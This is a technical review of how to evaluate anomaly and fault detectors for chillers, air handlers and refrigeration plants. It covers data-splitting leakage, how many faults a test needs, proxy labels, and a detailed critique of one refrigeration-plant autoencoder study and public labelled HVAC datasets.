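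Even with perfectly clean data, two detectors can have identical scores on every normal reading and opposite recall. For example, suppose two temperature sensors side by side in a duct always record the same value when both are healthy, and a third sensor is elsewhere. Detector A reconstructs both readings in the pair as their average, while Detector B copies each reading to its output. Both reconstruct the third sensor in the same way, with the same errors. On normal data, the average of the two equal readings is the reading itself, so A and B always have the same score, and cross-validation cannot distinguish them however the data is divided into folds.

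Now one of the paired sensors goes wrong, and the pair reads 1 and −1 in scaled units. A reconstructs both as 0, which adds 1² + (−1)² = 2 to its score. B copies the faulty readings, which adds nothing to its score. With a threshold of 1.5, which is above every normal score, A detects all such readings and B detects none.

Real sensors never agree exactly. A little noise gives A a small reconstruction error on the pair, while B still has none. An engineer who chose the model with the lowest held-out error would therefore choose B, which cannot detect the fault. The same selection rule would favor a large autoencoder that has learned to copy its input.

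### Why random splits give misleading scores

Standard k-fold cross-validation assigns readings to folds at random, which is reasonable if the readings are independent, but in a cooling plant each reading is nearly identical to the one before. *A Novel Semi-Supervised Data-Driven Method for Chiller Fault Diagnosis with Unlabeled Data* (2020) describes the data that Beghi and colleagues also used, recorded every ten seconds from the 316-kilowatt laboratory chiller. A day of testing one fault at one severity produced about 5,000 readings but covered only 27 combinations of load and water temperatures, or about 185 readings per combination.

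If an engineer split those readings at random into five folds, about 96% of the held-out readings would have a nearly identical reading in the training data, taken ten seconds earlier or later. A good result would show that the model could interpolate within those 27 conditions, but not that it could handle a new one.

Random splits will probably set the threshold too low for a detector trained on normal data. The held-out errors are almost as small as the training errors, so a threshold based on them will produce more false alarms than expected when the weather changes. Random splits also favour overly flexible models, since fitting the details of a particular afternoon helps a model predict the held-out minutes. Overlapping windows make this worse because neighbouring windows share most of their readings.

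Vieira, Bauler and colleagues (2025), in *Towards a more realistic evaluation of machine learning models*, treat such splits as a form of data leakage, in which flaws in collecting, sampling or preparing the data create relationships that do not exist in real use. Leakage can occur before training starts. For example, if an engineer scales each sensor by its range over the whole record, the training data already contain information about the hottest day in the test period. Selecting sensors or filling gaps using the whole record also leaks information from the test period. Each of these steps has to use only the training folds.

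### Matching the split to its purpose

An engineer should hold out data that differ from the training data in the way future data will. Five common ways of splitting a plant's records each suit a different use.

| Split | Held-out data | Question about deployment |
|---|---|---|
| Random | Single readings from throughout the record | Can the model fill gaps in a period it otherwise knows? |
| Blocked | Whole days or weeks from anywhere in the record | How often will it raise false alarms in weeks like these? |
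| Forward in time | The period following the training data | How would it have performed if installed on that date? |
| Season held out | All data from one season, such as summer | What happens in a season it has never seen? |
| Plant held out | All data from one or more plants | Will it work at a plant with no history of its own? |

A random split rarely produces the estimate operators need. A blocked split estimates the everyday false-alarm rate better, but the blocks should be long compared with the time the plant takes to change state. Readings on either side of a boundary are still similar, so the engineer should leave a gap between training and test blocks. The gap must be at least as long as the model's input window, and a day or more is safer because buildings warm and cool slowly.

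Blocked folds can also help find contamination. If a fault lasted for three weeks in March, a random split would put data from those weeks into every training set, and the model could learn the fault as normal. If the whole fault falls within one held-out block, its scores may stand out, and the engineer can compare the dates with the maintenance log. Blocking does not help with a fault present since installation, because every block contains it.

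In a blocked split, most models still train on data from after the test period. A forward-in-time split removes that advantage by training only on earlier data. For example, an engineer might train on January to June and test on July, then train on January to July and test on August. This reproduces what an operator would have seen, including sensor drift and setpoint changes. The early models have little training data, though, so they may perform worse than a detector trained on the full record.

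Holding out a whole season matters for a detector installed in autumn, because it will not run in summer until months later. The average across seasons can hide a poor result in one of them. In an invented example, false-alarm rates of 0.8%, 1.1%, 6.3% and 0.9% average 2.3%, but the 6.3% rate in summer would make the system unusable in that season. One year of data also contains only one summer, so even this test cannot show how much summers differ. Michau and Fink note in *Domain Adaptation for One-Class Classification* that complex industrial systems can face very different operating conditions over their long lives. A short record will contain only some of those conditions.

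For a supplier who wants to sell one model to many sites, the relevant test holds out whole plants. Benamirouche, Ziou and Fass (2026), in *A Transferable Autologistic Model for Predicting Rare Failures in Heterogeneous Equipment*, trained a common model on 17 of 27 simulated refrigerators and held out the other ten. The refrigerators had different sensors, so the model's input marks whether each reading is available, which lets the model distinguish a missing sensor from one that reads zero. The researchers also adapted the common model to each of the ten using a limited amount of that refrigerator's data, which tests a different situation, a new site with a short history.

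A model tested on held-out plants may still have trained on the same weather. If all the plants are in one city and their records cover the same heatwave, the training data from the other plants includes that heatwave. A supplier planning to install the model next year needs to test it on held-out plants, using records from after the training period.

### How much the split changes the result

The best measurements of this effect come from studies of bearings, the parts that support rotating shafts. Researchers record the vibration of healthy and damaged bearings, cut each recording into short segments, and train a model to recognise the damage. If segments from one bearing appear in both the training and test data, the model can score well by recognising that bearing rather than the damage.

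This mistake is widespread. Vieira and colleagues examined 18 papers from 2025 that trained and tested on the same dataset. Eight split the data at random, and nine split it by operating condition, such as load or speed, which leaves the same bearings in both the training and test sets. One paper did not explain its split. Thirteen of the 18 reported results above 99%. The sample is small, but they also cite a review of 55 papers from 2020 to 2024 in which only six had split their data rigorously.

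In earlier studies that introduced stricter splits, accuracy fell from near 100% to around 40–60%, depending on the set-up. Reduced leakage may not explain all of that fall, because reserving some bearings for testing leaves fewer for training, which tends to make a model worse. Some of these studies also had data from the same healthy bearing in both the training and test sets, so they did not remove all the leakage.

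Vieira and colleagues avoided the problem of fewer training bearings by training a model once and changing only the test data. The table gives their results for a neural network that uses vibration frequencies, on datasets from three universities. The scores are AUROC values, where 0.5 is no better than guessing and 1 is perfect.

| Test data | Ottawa | Paderborn | Case Western Reserve |
|---|---|---|---|
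| Only bearings absent from training | 0.90 | 0.61 | 0.64 |
| Includes training bearings at a new load, speed or fault severity | 0.94 | 0.92 | 1.00 |
| Later parts of the training recordings | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

On the Paderborn data, the same trained model was either perfect or only slightly better than guessing, depending on which recordings the researchers used to test it. The smaller effect on the Ottawa data shows that the size of the error varies greatly between datasets.

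Leakage can also lead researchers to choose the wrong model. In a simulation where the best possible accuracy was 90.3%, logistic regression memorised the bearings it was trained on. When the test included those bearings, it scored above 90.3% and appeared to beat a small decision tree. On new bearings, the tree did better whenever there were at least four bearings to train on.

The bearing results are only an analogy for cooling plant. The bearing models were trained on labelled damage and had to work on bearings that were not in their training data, while a chiller detector is often trained and used on a single chiller, so testing it on later data from that chiller is legitimate. Cutting one continuous recording into pieces and scattering them across the training and test sets is a problem for chillers too, but the fall to 40–60% should not be taken as a forecast for them.

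Lyu, Li and colleagues (2021) isolated the effect of time in a study of IT operations, *An Empirical Study of the Impact of Data Splitting Decisions*. They predicted failures among 627,000 computing jobs at Google and in over 7 million records from hard disks at Backblaze, a storage company. When they trained on a random 70% of the data, the average AUROC was 0.98 for jobs and 0.99 for disks. When they split the same data by time, it was 0.94 for jobs and 0.91 for disks.

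To find out which figures were more realistic, Lyu and colleagues set aside the second half of each record as a stand-in for the future. In one test on the disks, a random split of the first half gave a random-forest model an estimated AUROC of 0.986, but its AUROC on the later data was 0.923. With a split by time, the estimate was 0.934 and the later result 0.927. The random split overestimated performance partly because the disk failure rate fell from 0.19% to 0.02% over the year. It let the models train on examples from the whole year, including some later than those they were tested on.

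There seems to be no controlled comparison for chillers and air handlers like the one on bearings. Tan, Jin and colleagues (2020) ran the nearest test in *Generalizing Fault Detection Against Domain Shifts Using Stratification-Aware Cross-Validation*, using labelled data on six faults from the 316-kilowatt chiller and 25 from air handlers. In each experiment they held out all data on one fault type, rather than a period or machine, developed a detector on the rest, and counted how often it missed the held-out type.

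The detectors missed few faults of most removed types, perhaps because those types resembled ones they had trained on. For the harder types, which included refrigerant leakage and condenser fouling in the chiller, models chosen by ordinary k-fold cross-validation missed many more faults than models chosen by holding out a further fault type in each fold. Tan and colleagues thus found that cross-validation with random folds can select the wrong model for cooling equipment too, but their remedy needs labelled examples of several fault types.

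*Are Ensemble Classifiers Powerful Enough* (2020) describes another stricter test on the same chiller. The training data contained normal operation and the most severe faults, and one of the two test sets contained milder faults together with normal data collected under different circumstances. Without the new normal data, a detector that flags anything unfamiliar would score well. But all of this work used one chiller, so it cannot show whether a model would work on another.

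### What published HVAC studies report

Readers of HVAC papers often cannot tell which kind of split produced a result. *Reproducibility of Machine Learning-Based Fault Detection and Diagnosis for HVAC Systems* (2025) reviewed 65 conference papers published between 2014 and 2024. Two researchers checked each paper against a list of details needed to repeat the work, and on average the papers gave about a third of them.

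About 60% of the papers described how they split their data. Of all papers, 34% used a single split, 12% used separate training, validation and test sets, 9% used cross-validation, and 5% tested on data from outside both training and validation. The review does not give the share of splits that were random, so it cannot show how many results leakage affected. It recommends splitting data chronologically.

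By contrast, 91% of the papers named their performance measures, most often accuracy, precision, F1 and recall. An F1 score of 0.98 is hard to interpret without knowing whether the test readings were taken seconds or months after the training data.

Other researchers can seldom check these results. Only two papers linked to their code, and one link was broken, although the reviewers later found the code elsewhere. About 72% did not say whether their data were public, for sale or proprietary. Comparisons between models are also doubtful, because only 5% of the papers mentioned tuning the simpler models used for comparison, and a carefully tuned new method can easily beat a poorly tuned old one. The review covered only conference papers, which are often short, so journal articles may be more complete.

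Perfect scores also occur in this field. *Choosing an energy-efficient software architecture for building system diagnostic support* (2026), which compiles results for chillers and air handlers, reports that fine-tuning the language model GPT-3.5 on labelled air-handler faults raised its recall from 25% to 100%, with no false alarms. The result may be sound, but given the experience with bearings, a reader should check how the data were split. The compilation marks many of the underlying counts of correct and missed faults as not reported, and readers cannot calculate the uncertainty of a percentage without them.

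### How many faults a test needs

Suppose a detector catches all n faults in a test. If its true miss rate is p and the faults are independent, the chance of this happening is (1 − p)ⁿ. The highest miss rate still compatible with the result, at 95% confidence, is the one that makes this chance 5%:

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n.

The 3 comes from −ln 0.05, which is 2.996. The same rule applies to any event that did not occur in n independent trials, so 30 independent days without a false alarm show only that false alarms occur on fewer than about 10% of days.

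An engineer needs 29 faults to show that recall is at least 90%, because 29 is the smallest n for which 0.9ⁿ is 5% or less. The last column of the table shows how long a test would take if the faults were failures that each plant had once every five years.

| Faults tested, none missed | Lowest plausible recall (95% confidence) | Plant-years needed |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 55% | 25 |
| 12 | 78% | 60 |
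| 29 | 90% | 145 |
| 59 | 95% | 295 |

If the detector misses one fault, showing 90% recall takes 46 faults, or 230 plant-years, instead of 29 faults. Even a detector with a true recall of 95% would have only a 23% chance of catching all 29.

An operator with 145 similar plants could collect the evidence in about a year if the faults are independent, but they may not be. If 20 of the failures came from the same defective compressor part, a detector that recognised only that defect would pass most of the test. The bound also applies only to the mixture of faults in the test. A detector could catch 29 compressor failures and still be unable to detect a refrigerant leak. Laboratories can avoid the wait by creating faults on purpose, but then the researchers determine the mixture.

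False-alarm rates are much easier to establish. If false alarms occur independently, three unit-years without one are enough to show that the rate is below one per unit per year. Ten units would accumulate three unit-years in under four months, but the result would apply only to the seasons those months covered.

In both calculations, n has to count independent cases. A month without a false alarm contains 43,200 minutes, and 3/43,200 would suggest a rate below 0.007% per minute, but those minutes are far from independent. In a simple model where each reading depends on the previous one with correlation ρ, n readings carry about as much information about an average as

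n × (1 − ρ) / (1 + ρ)

independent ones. With ρ = 0.99, the 1,440 minutes in a day are worth about seven. Vieira and colleagues met the same problem in their Ottawa tests, where up to 240 test segments came from only 24 recordings.

Repeating cross-validation does not create more evidence. With five folds, any two training sets share three-quarters of their data, and all five come from the same plant and year. If the five false-alarm rates are close together, the model is stable within that year, but its false-alarm rate could still be quite different the next year.

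### Choosing a model without labels

An engineer with several candidate detectors and no known faults still has to choose one. Comparing the detectors' errors on held-out normal data is a reasonable way to reject models that predict badly, because large ordinary errors hide small faults. Among models that predict well, choosing the one with the lowest error can favour a model that copies its input. Every other selection method also relies on an assumption about faults that normal data cannot confirm.

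One option is to insert artificial anomalies, as Wen and Chen did with electricity data, and choose the detector that finds the most at a fixed false-alarm rate. This would expose the copying detector in the earlier example. The method works only if a detector that finds the inserted anomalies also finds real faults, and feedback control can easily make that false.

Suppose an engineer adds 2 °C to the recorded supply-air temperature to imitate a biased sensor. In the altered data, the recorded temperature is 2 °C above its setpoint and the cooling-valve command is unchanged. In a real air handler, the controller would respond to the false reading by opening the valve until the recorded temperature returned to its setpoint. The air would then be 2 °C too cold and the valve command would be unusually high. A detector that relies mainly on the gap between recorded temperature and setpoint would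 catch every inserted anomaly and miss the real fault.

It is therefore better to insert anomalies in a simulation that includes the controller, so that the other readings respond. The engineer can also follow Tan and colleagues in tuning the detector on some kinds of artificial fault and testing it on others. The anomalies also need to vary in size, since the best detector for a 5 °C error may not be the best for a slow drift of 0.5 °C.

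An engineer can also choose a detector by training several and preferring the one whose alarms best match those of the rest. This works if most of the detectors are better than guessing and make their mistakes independently. For example, if three detectors each catch 70% of faults and their misses are independent, at least two of them will catch 78% of faults. But if all three were trained on the same data, recorded while a valve was leaking, they may all have learned to treat the leak as normal, and they would then agree with one another while missing it. Choosing by agreement can also reject the best detector, as when four similar autoencoders miss a fault that a single regression model detects.

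If other plants have labelled faults, the engineer can choose the model that works best there. *Data-driven fault diagnosis for heterogeneous chillers using domain adaptation techniques* (van de Sand, Corasaniti and Reiff-Stephan, 2021) combines labelled data from one chiller with unlabelled data from a chiller of another type, and reports high diagnostic accuracy on the second chiller without training on any of its fault labels. *Study on a Fault Diagnosis Method for Heterogeneous Chiller Units* (Feng, Liu and colleagues, 2025) also uses pseudo-labels, which are a model's own predictions treated as correct. These methods assume that a fault changes both chillers in related ways. If it does not, pseudo-labels can reinforce the model's mistakes.

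Inspections can replace some of these assumptions with evidence, but it is hard to choose which days to inspect. In the first section's invented table of 1,000 days, five of the 936 days without an alarm had a fault. A technician who checked 30 of those 936 days at random would have about an 85% chance of finding none of the five.

Tan and colleagues tried to direct such checks to the most doubtful cases. They trained groups of five or ten classifiers and selected readings that the group judged normal but with high uncertainty. The checks reduced the number of missed faults, assuming that an expert would judge every selected reading correctly. For fault types absent from training, disagreement among the classifiers was a better indicator of missed faults than how close their average score came to the threshold. In the researchers' earlier work on mild forms of known faults, closeness to the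 threshold was more reliable. An engineer without labels does not know which kind of fault the detector is missing, so cannot tell which indicator to use.

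## Eighteen months of data from one refrigeration plant

The refrigeration-plant autoencoder described earlier came out of a joint project between Siemens, the Austrian refrigeration company Hauser, the Austrian Institute of Technology and TU Wien. The model dates from 2022 and is now mostly of historical interest, but the test is still instructive because the researchers had a working plant and no confirmed fault labels. They described their substitute for labels in enough detail for readers to check it.

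Hauser wanted to monitor refrigeration systems in hundreds of locations and possibly sell the monitoring as a service. Holly and colleagues therefore looked for a method that needed no fault records, could handle sensors added over time, and would transfer to similar plants. They tested it on only one cooling unit, so they did not show whether it would transfer.

### Four test periods of 54 days

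The data came from 34 sensors over 18 months, and the volume of readings grew greatly in that time. The researchers considered the first ten months too unrepresentative for testing. They divided the last eight months into four folds of 54 days each and tested the autoencoder on each fold after training it on the other three. They then repeated the procedure with the first ten months added to the training data. Because each fold was a continuous block, the test avoided the main problem with random splits.

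The stated durations are slightly inconsistent. Four folds of 54 days make 216 days, or about seven months. The most likely explanation is that the researchers cut the whole record into ten equal datasets, since they number the test folds 7 to 10, and ten times 54 days is just under 18 months. The "first ten months" would then be the first six datasets, which cover 324 days, or nearly eleven months.

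Holly and colleagues place one anomaly near sample 12,000 in dataset 8 and another near sample 16,000 in dataset 9, but a 54-day fold holds only 7,776 ten-minute windows. Both positions make sense if the numbering starts with dataset 7 and continues through the next two, so that dataset 8 covers samples 7,777 to 15,552. The first anomaly would then fall about 29 days into dataset 8 and the second about three days into dataset 9, roughly four weeks later. If the windows overlapped, the same numbers would give different dates, so the interval between the anomalies is uncertain.

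### Labels made from expert limits

To score the autoencoder, the researchers needed to know which windows were faulty. They generated proxy labels in four steps.

1. They set limits for each signal, using expert knowledge, the plant's control system, failure logs and technical documents. Where no expert knowledge was available, they used a 98% confidence interval.
2. They called a minute anomalous if at least 10 of the 37 signals were outside their limits.
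3. They called a ten-minute window anomalous if all ten of its minutes were.
4. They smoothed the resulting series of zeros and ones, and labelled a window anomalous if the smoothed value was at least 0.5.

The three time signals cannot indicate a fault, so in practice about 10 of the 34 sensors had to be out of range at the same time. This protects the labels against stray readings. If each sensor were independently out of range 2% of the time, ten would be out of range together in fewer than one minute in a billion.

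The same rule excludes many real faults. If a condenser fan fails and pushes six readings out of range, including the condensing pressure and compressor power, the label stays at "healthy", and the test counts any alarm from the autoencoder as false. The rule can also label a healthy plant as faulty, for example if a heatwave pushes ten readings past fixed limits.

These labels in effect come from a second detector, built from the kind of expert limits that the paper describes as the state of the art. The autoencoder cannot outperform the labels if they are treated as the truth. Any fault it finds that the limits miss lowers its measured precision, although finding such faults is the main reason to install it.

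### How the autoencoder scored

In the table, precision and recall measure agreement with the proxy labels, not with confirmed faults.

| Source of the alarms | F1 score | Precision | Recall | Jaccard index | Consistency score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Autoencoder trained on the last eight months | 0.562 | 0.661 | 0.489 | 0.391 | 0.920 |
| Autoencoder with the first ten months added | 0.527 | 0.564 | 0.495 | 0.358 | 0.773 |
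| Proxy labels | – | – | – | – | 0.619 |

With the shorter training period, the autoencoder flagged about half of the windows labelled anomalous. About a third of the windows it flagged were not labelled anomalous. The researchers describe the F1 score as satisfying.

The Jaccard index divides the number of windows that both the autoencoder and the labels marked by the number that at least one of them marked. It may look like separate evidence, but it follows directly from F1. If TP is the number of windows that both marked, FP the number only the autoencoder marked, and FN the number only the labels marked, then

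F1 = 2TP ÷ (2TP + FP + FN) and Jaccard = TP ÷ (TP + FP + FN),

which gives Jaccard = F1 ÷ (2 − F1). For the two training periods, this formula gives 0.562 ÷ 1.438 = 0.391 and 0.527 ÷ 1.473 = 0.358, exactly as in the table. The index will always rank detectors in the same order as F1.

The autoencoder's recall of 0.489 can reflect late detection as well as missed anomalies. Holly and colleagues report that the labels marked the anomaly earlier than the autoencoder did. If the labels marked a ten-day episode from the start and the autoencoder responded on day six, its recall would be 50% even though it found the episode. A delay of several days might be acceptable for a slow refrigerant leak, but in a cold store that is warming up, the food would probably spoil.

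### What the consistency score rewards

The researchers knew that their labels were imperfect. The labels also switched on and off during what looked like a single anomaly, while the autoencoder's alarm was steadier. To measure this, they devised a consistency score, based on the assumption that real faults often persist. If the alarm for an anomaly a is on during N separate intervals, the j-th of which starts at sⱼ and ends at eⱼ, its consistency is

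κₐ = Σ (eⱼ − sⱼ) ÷ (e_N − s₁).

This is the share of time the alarm was on, measured from when it first came on to when it last went off. An alarm that is on from hour 0 to hour 4 and again from hour 6 to hour 12 scores 10 ÷ 12, or 0.83. For a whole model, the researchers average the scores for all anomalies, weighted by length, which is the same as dividing the total time in alarm by the total length of the anomalies.

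The consistency score doesn't take into account the condition of the plant. An alarm that stayed on from installation onward would form a single interval and score 1, higher than the autoencoder's 0.920. Its F1 would be only 0.18 if, for example, the labels marked 10% of windows as anomalous. The consistency score is therefore informative only alongside a measure of accuracy, and here that measure depends on labels whose reliability is in doubt.

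The score can also penalise early warning. Suppose one detector raises a two-hour alarm at the start of Monday, then stays off until Wednesday and on through the end of Thursday. It has been on for 50 of 96 hours, so its consistency is 0.52. A second detector that comes on only on Wednesday and stays on scores 1, despite giving its first warning two days later. Since the proxy labels detected the anomaly earlier than the autoencoder, this effect may explain part of the gap between 0.619 and 0.920.

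Another part may come from the rule of ten signals. If the number of signals out of range hovered between eight and twelve during a long disturbance, the label would keep changing even though the plant's condition hardly changed. The autoencoder averages its error over all the signals, so one signal crossing a limit has little effect on that average.

The result also depends on how the intervals are grouped. Two alarms that each last two hours, with 20 hours between them, score 4 ÷ 24, or 0.17, if counted as one anomaly and 1 if counted as two. Holly and colleagues do not give a rule for deciding when a gap ends an anomaly, so another team could not reliably compare its scores with theirs.

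The consistency of the labels helps in interpreting the F1 score. Between the first and last labelled minutes of each anomaly, the labels were on for only 61.9% of the time. If the fault was present throughout, a perfect detector would be on for the whole of each such period and at no other time, yet its precision would be 0.619 and its F1 score about 0.76. The autoencoder's precision was similar, at 0.661, and many of its apparent false alarms may have been correct alarms during gaps in the labels. Checking this would require the times of the individual alarms. The F1 score of 0.562 could therefore understate the autoencoder's performance, but it could also overstate it if the labels and the autoencoder missed the same faults.

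### Did the first ten months help?

Adding the early data lowered every score except recall, which rose by 0.006. Holly and colleagues still suggest that these data improve the autoencoder, because it then detected the anomaly in dataset 9 slightly earlier, though they do not say how much earlier.

Based on its precision and recall, the autoencoder trained on the shorter period flagged about 74 windows for every 100 that were labelled anomalous. Of those 74, 49 matched a label and 25 did not. With the early data added, it flagged about 88, of which 50 matched and 38 did not, so nearly all the extra flags fell outside the windows labelled anomalous.

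A detector that raises more alarms will tend to raise some of them sooner. Lowering the threshold of the model trained on the shorter period might have produced an equally early warning, so a fair comparison would set both models to flag the same number of windows. An earlier warning can justify a lower F1 score in food storage, but one slightly earlier detection is weak evidence for choosing a training set.

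It was reasonable to expect the early data to help. If the record consists of ten datasets of equal length, the early data included the same date a year earlier for about four-fifths of the test days. Without the early data, the autoencoder had no training data from the same time of year as most test days. A real installation would also have needed the early data, because at the start of dataset 8 the only other history was the 54 days of dataset 7.

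Poor data quality probably limited the benefit of the longer training history. The first ten months made up two-thirds of the enlarged training set, although the researchers had judged them unfit for testing. The researchers replaced missing signals with random values drawn from a normal distribution with each signal's mean and standard deviation. These values are plausible individually but do not vary with the other sensors' readings, so an autoencoder trained on them learns that the usual relationships between sensors need not hold. Leaving out the replaced signals or marking them as unavailable would have helped separate the benefit of a longer history from the harm from invented readings.

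### Anomalies and later data in the training folds

The researchers do not report removing anomalous periods before training. When they tested on dataset 8, the training data included the anomaly in dataset 9, and vice versa. This probably raised the threshold in both cases, which may be one reason the autoencoder responded later than the labelled times. The autoencoder detected both anomalies despite this contamination, which counts in its favour.

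The training data for three of the four test periods also included readings taken after the test period, so only the test on dataset 10 resembled real use. Dataset 10 contained neither of the two anomalies, so the results do not show whether a detector installed before either one would have caught it.

Holly and colleagues also used the proxy labels to help set the threshold. They describe no separate data for that step, so they probably scored the autoencoder against the same labels they had used to tune it. The bias may be small, because their ROC curves compare only three thresholds for each training period and they did not otherwise use the labels in training. An engineer at another plant would have to write new limits or assume that the same constant c would work.

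The paper includes no simpler model for comparison, such as principal component analysis. It therefore cannot show whether the plant needed a neural network.

### One anomaly in the log

The paper's strongest evidence is that the autoencoder found what the researchers call the main anomaly, which the plant's log files also recorded. This evidence does not depend on the proxy labels, and the autoencoder did not train on the logs. The labels also marked the anomaly, but their agreement with the log is weaker evidence because the expert limits were based partly on failure logs.

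The researchers do not say what failed or how long before the log entry the alarm began. They mention no log entry for the other anomaly. They also do not say whether the autoencoder missed any failures recorded in the logs. A list of those would have been a better test of recall than the proxy labels. The autoencoder detected the only confirmed event, so the lower limit for recall is 5%, using the calculation in the previous section.

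The test contains thousands of windows, but two main episodes account for much of the result, and longer episodes affect the scores more. If one episode filled 2,880 windows (20 days) and another filled 72 (half a day), a detector that missed the short one completely could still have a recall of nearly 98%. The two episodes also may not be independent, since the localisation method pointed mainly to the same component both times.

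Holly and colleagues acknowledge that their labels contain errors and defend them as the best reference available. That is reasonable, and by publishing the consistency score alongside F1 they at least showed that the labels were unstable. They also conclude that scalable detection is feasible and say they are sure the results will transfer to other applications, which is more than the test supports. In the test, an autoencoder trained on untidy data from a working plant, without confirmed fault labels, raised a steady alarm during an event that the plant's log also recorded. The expert limits triggered an alarm sooner, and the test gives no usable estimate of how many faults either method would miss.

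### Later work

The researchers planned to put the system into production and to study whether the rise in reconstruction error could be predicted. Some of them continued to work together. Kemnitz and Schall of Siemens and Schoeffl and Stiftinger of Hauser helped write a 2023 paper on deploying industrial AI close to the machines, which is listed in *Federated Learning Systems in the Industrial Internet of Things* (Blumauer-Hießl, 2025), a thesis from the same Siemens research group. There seems to be no published follow-up that tests the 2022 detector against a larger set of confirmed faults.

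Another team at the Austrian Institute of Technology addressed the labelling problem in 2026, using air handlers. In *AI for Sustainable Building Operations*, Wachsenegger, Buruzs and colleagues analysed two years of data from a transport terminal. They also wrote expert rules, for conditions such as simultaneous heating and cooling, but used them mainly to remove known anomalies from the training data and as a partial reference. In the period analysed, the rules flagged only one group of events, 43 carbon dioxide readings below 350 parts per million. Outdoor air contains about 420, so the sensor was probably wrong. An F1 score against these labels would have measured little besides how well a model detected that sensor's errors.

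The team instead looked for periods that several methods flagged together. They trained two autoencoders and derived three anomaly scores from each, one from the reconstruction error and two from clustering the model's compressed representation of the data. When they modelled 18 continuous signals together, each of the six scores flagged between 1.1% and 1.4% of the six-hour windows. Agreement among the six scores is weaker evidence than agreement among six independent methods would be, because the scores come from only two models trained on the same data.

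The clearest episode in that analysis came on 3 and 4 December 2023, when all six scores flagged consecutive windows. Weather records showed heavy snow and low temperatures then, and Wachsenegger and colleagues think the air handler may simply have been responding to these conditions. They describe their detections as possible faults for an expert to check.

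## Tests on created, simulated and confirmed faults

To measure how many faults a detector misses, engineers need faults that are known independently of the detector. Researchers get them by damaging or misadjusting equipment in a laboratory, simulating faults on a computer, or inspecting working equipment and confirming what is wrong. In a laboratory or simulation, they know exactly what each fault is and when it started, but they choose which faults to include and how severe they are. Faults confirmed in working plants are more realistic, but there are few of them, and nobody knows how many others went unnoticed.

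### One laboratory chiller

Much of the research on chiller faults, including work by Beghi, Tan and others, relies on data from one 316-kilowatt laboratory chiller. Researchers at Purdue University ran the tests in the late 1990s for ASHRAE, the American engineering society for heating and cooling, and the data are known by the project number, RP-1043. They imposed seven faults: low water flow through the condenser, low water flow through the evaporator, too little refrigerant, too much refrigerant, too much oil, a fouled condenser, and non-condensable gas (such as air) in the refrigerant. They tested each fault at four severities, in many cases from 10% to 40%.

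Some of these faults are much easier to detect than others. *Choosing an energy-efficient software architecture for building system diagnostic support*, which compiles published results, lists one method that compared the chiller with a physical model. The method detected 100% of non-condensable gas cases, 69% of condenser fouling cases, 62% of refrigerant leaks, 51% of cases with reduced evaporator water flow, and 20% of cases with excess oil. The unweighted average is 60%, but the same method would average about 50% if the test left out non-condensable gas.

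Detection also depends on how severe the fault is. *Performance Evaluation of a Reciprocating Chiller* (Milesi-Ferretti, 2002) reports laboratory tests of a diagnostic method called MATCH, which detected and diagnosed condenser fouling and a wrong refrigerant charge from a severity of 20% upwards, but evaporator fouling and a blocked liquid line only from 30%. *Radiator Fault Detection in a Multi-Energy Source Building Using Unsupervised Learning Techniques* (Monghasemi, Vadiee and colleagues, 2024) reports that a one-class SVM detected severe stuck-valve faults well in a simulated office, but milder ones less well.

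The RP-1043 data cover one chiller with one fault at a time, and none of the seven faults is in a sensor or the controls. The data also contain no gradual deterioration. In a working plant, refrigerant may leak over several months while the weather changes, which makes the effects of the leak and the season hard to separate. In the laboratory, the chiller ran under chosen conditions with a fixed share of its refrigerant missing, so the fault's effect is much easier to isolate by comparison with healthy operation.

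### The Berkeley Lab datasets

Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory (LBNL) has led the effort to provide a wider range of labelled data. *A labeled dataset for building HVAC systems* (Granderson, Lin and colleagues, 2023) describes the largest known public collection, with seven types of system, 257 fault cases and 8 billion data values. Most of the collection is simulated. The table is based on LBNL's online catalogue.

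| Equipment | Types of fault | Origin | Length of data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chiller plant | 7 | Simulation | 1 year |
| Single-duct air handler | 5 | Simulation | 1 year |
| Dual-duct air handler | 15 | Simulation | 1 year |
| Fan coil unit | 17 | Simulation | 1 year |
| Two fan-powered terminal units | 10 each | Simulation | 1 year |
| Boiler plant | 5 | Simulation | 1 year |
| Five rooftop units | 10 | Simulation, laboratory and field | 1 to 183 days |
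| Earlier air-handler and rooftop-unit data | 4 to 9 per system | Laboratory and simulation | 1 to 7 days |

The researchers simulated a biased outdoor sensor in the single-duct air handler by raising or lowering its output by 2 °C or 4 °C. They simulated a stuck damper by overriding its position, and a leaking cooling valve by leaving it 10% to 50% open when the controller commanded it to close. The simulation includes the control sequences, so the other readings respond to the fault, which avoids the main weakness of adding errors to recorded data.

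The severity levels vary widely in physical effect. For severe fouling on the air side of a heating coil, the researchers tripled the resistance to airflow and cut heat transfer by 10%. For minor fouling, they raised the resistance by 10% and left heat transfer unchanged. An operator might not want an alarm for the minor case, but a detector that doesn't flag it gets a lower score.

Each file contains one fault at one severity, so the collection cannot be used to test detection of several faults at once, although real systems often have more than one. In the simulated files the fault usually stays at the same severity all year, so they cannot be used to test detection of slow deterioration. Granderson and colleagues also note that data from real automation systems have gaps, wrong sensor readings and unlabelled faults, which a simulation does not reproduce unless someone adds them. The collection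 has no supermarket refrigeration plant or cold store.

It does include two rooftop units in working buildings in Connecticut, one on a restaurant and one on a distribution centre. Their faults arose naturally: a compressor that did not switch between stages correctly, and a shortage of refrigerant. These cases are valuable, but two are far too few to estimate recall.

### What counts as a fault, and as one test

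Even when testers know everything about the equipment, a detector's score depends on how they use that knowledge. Frank, Lin and colleagues (2019), in *A performance evaluation framework for building fault detection and diagnosis algorithms*, reviewed test methods in five industries and interviewed six experts on buildings. They concluded that every test must define a fault and an input sample, which is the set of data for which the test produces a single result.

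Whether an air handler with a cooling valve stuck open counts as faulty depends on the definition of a fault. Under a condition-based definition, it is faulty for as long as the valve is stuck. Under a behaviour-based definition, it is faulty only while it does something wrong, such as heating and cooling at the same time. That fault disappears when the weather turns warm and the unit needs to cool anyway, although the valve is still stuck. Under an outcome-based definition, the unit is faulty if a measured result, such as its chilled water use, differs from the expected value. Studies use all three definitions but rarely specify which one they are using.

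An input sample can be a single reading or the data from a regular interval, such as a day. In a longer report on the same framework, *Metrics and Methods to Assess Building Fault Detection and Diagnosis Tools*, Frank, Lin and colleagues (2019) add a third question: which performance measures to use.

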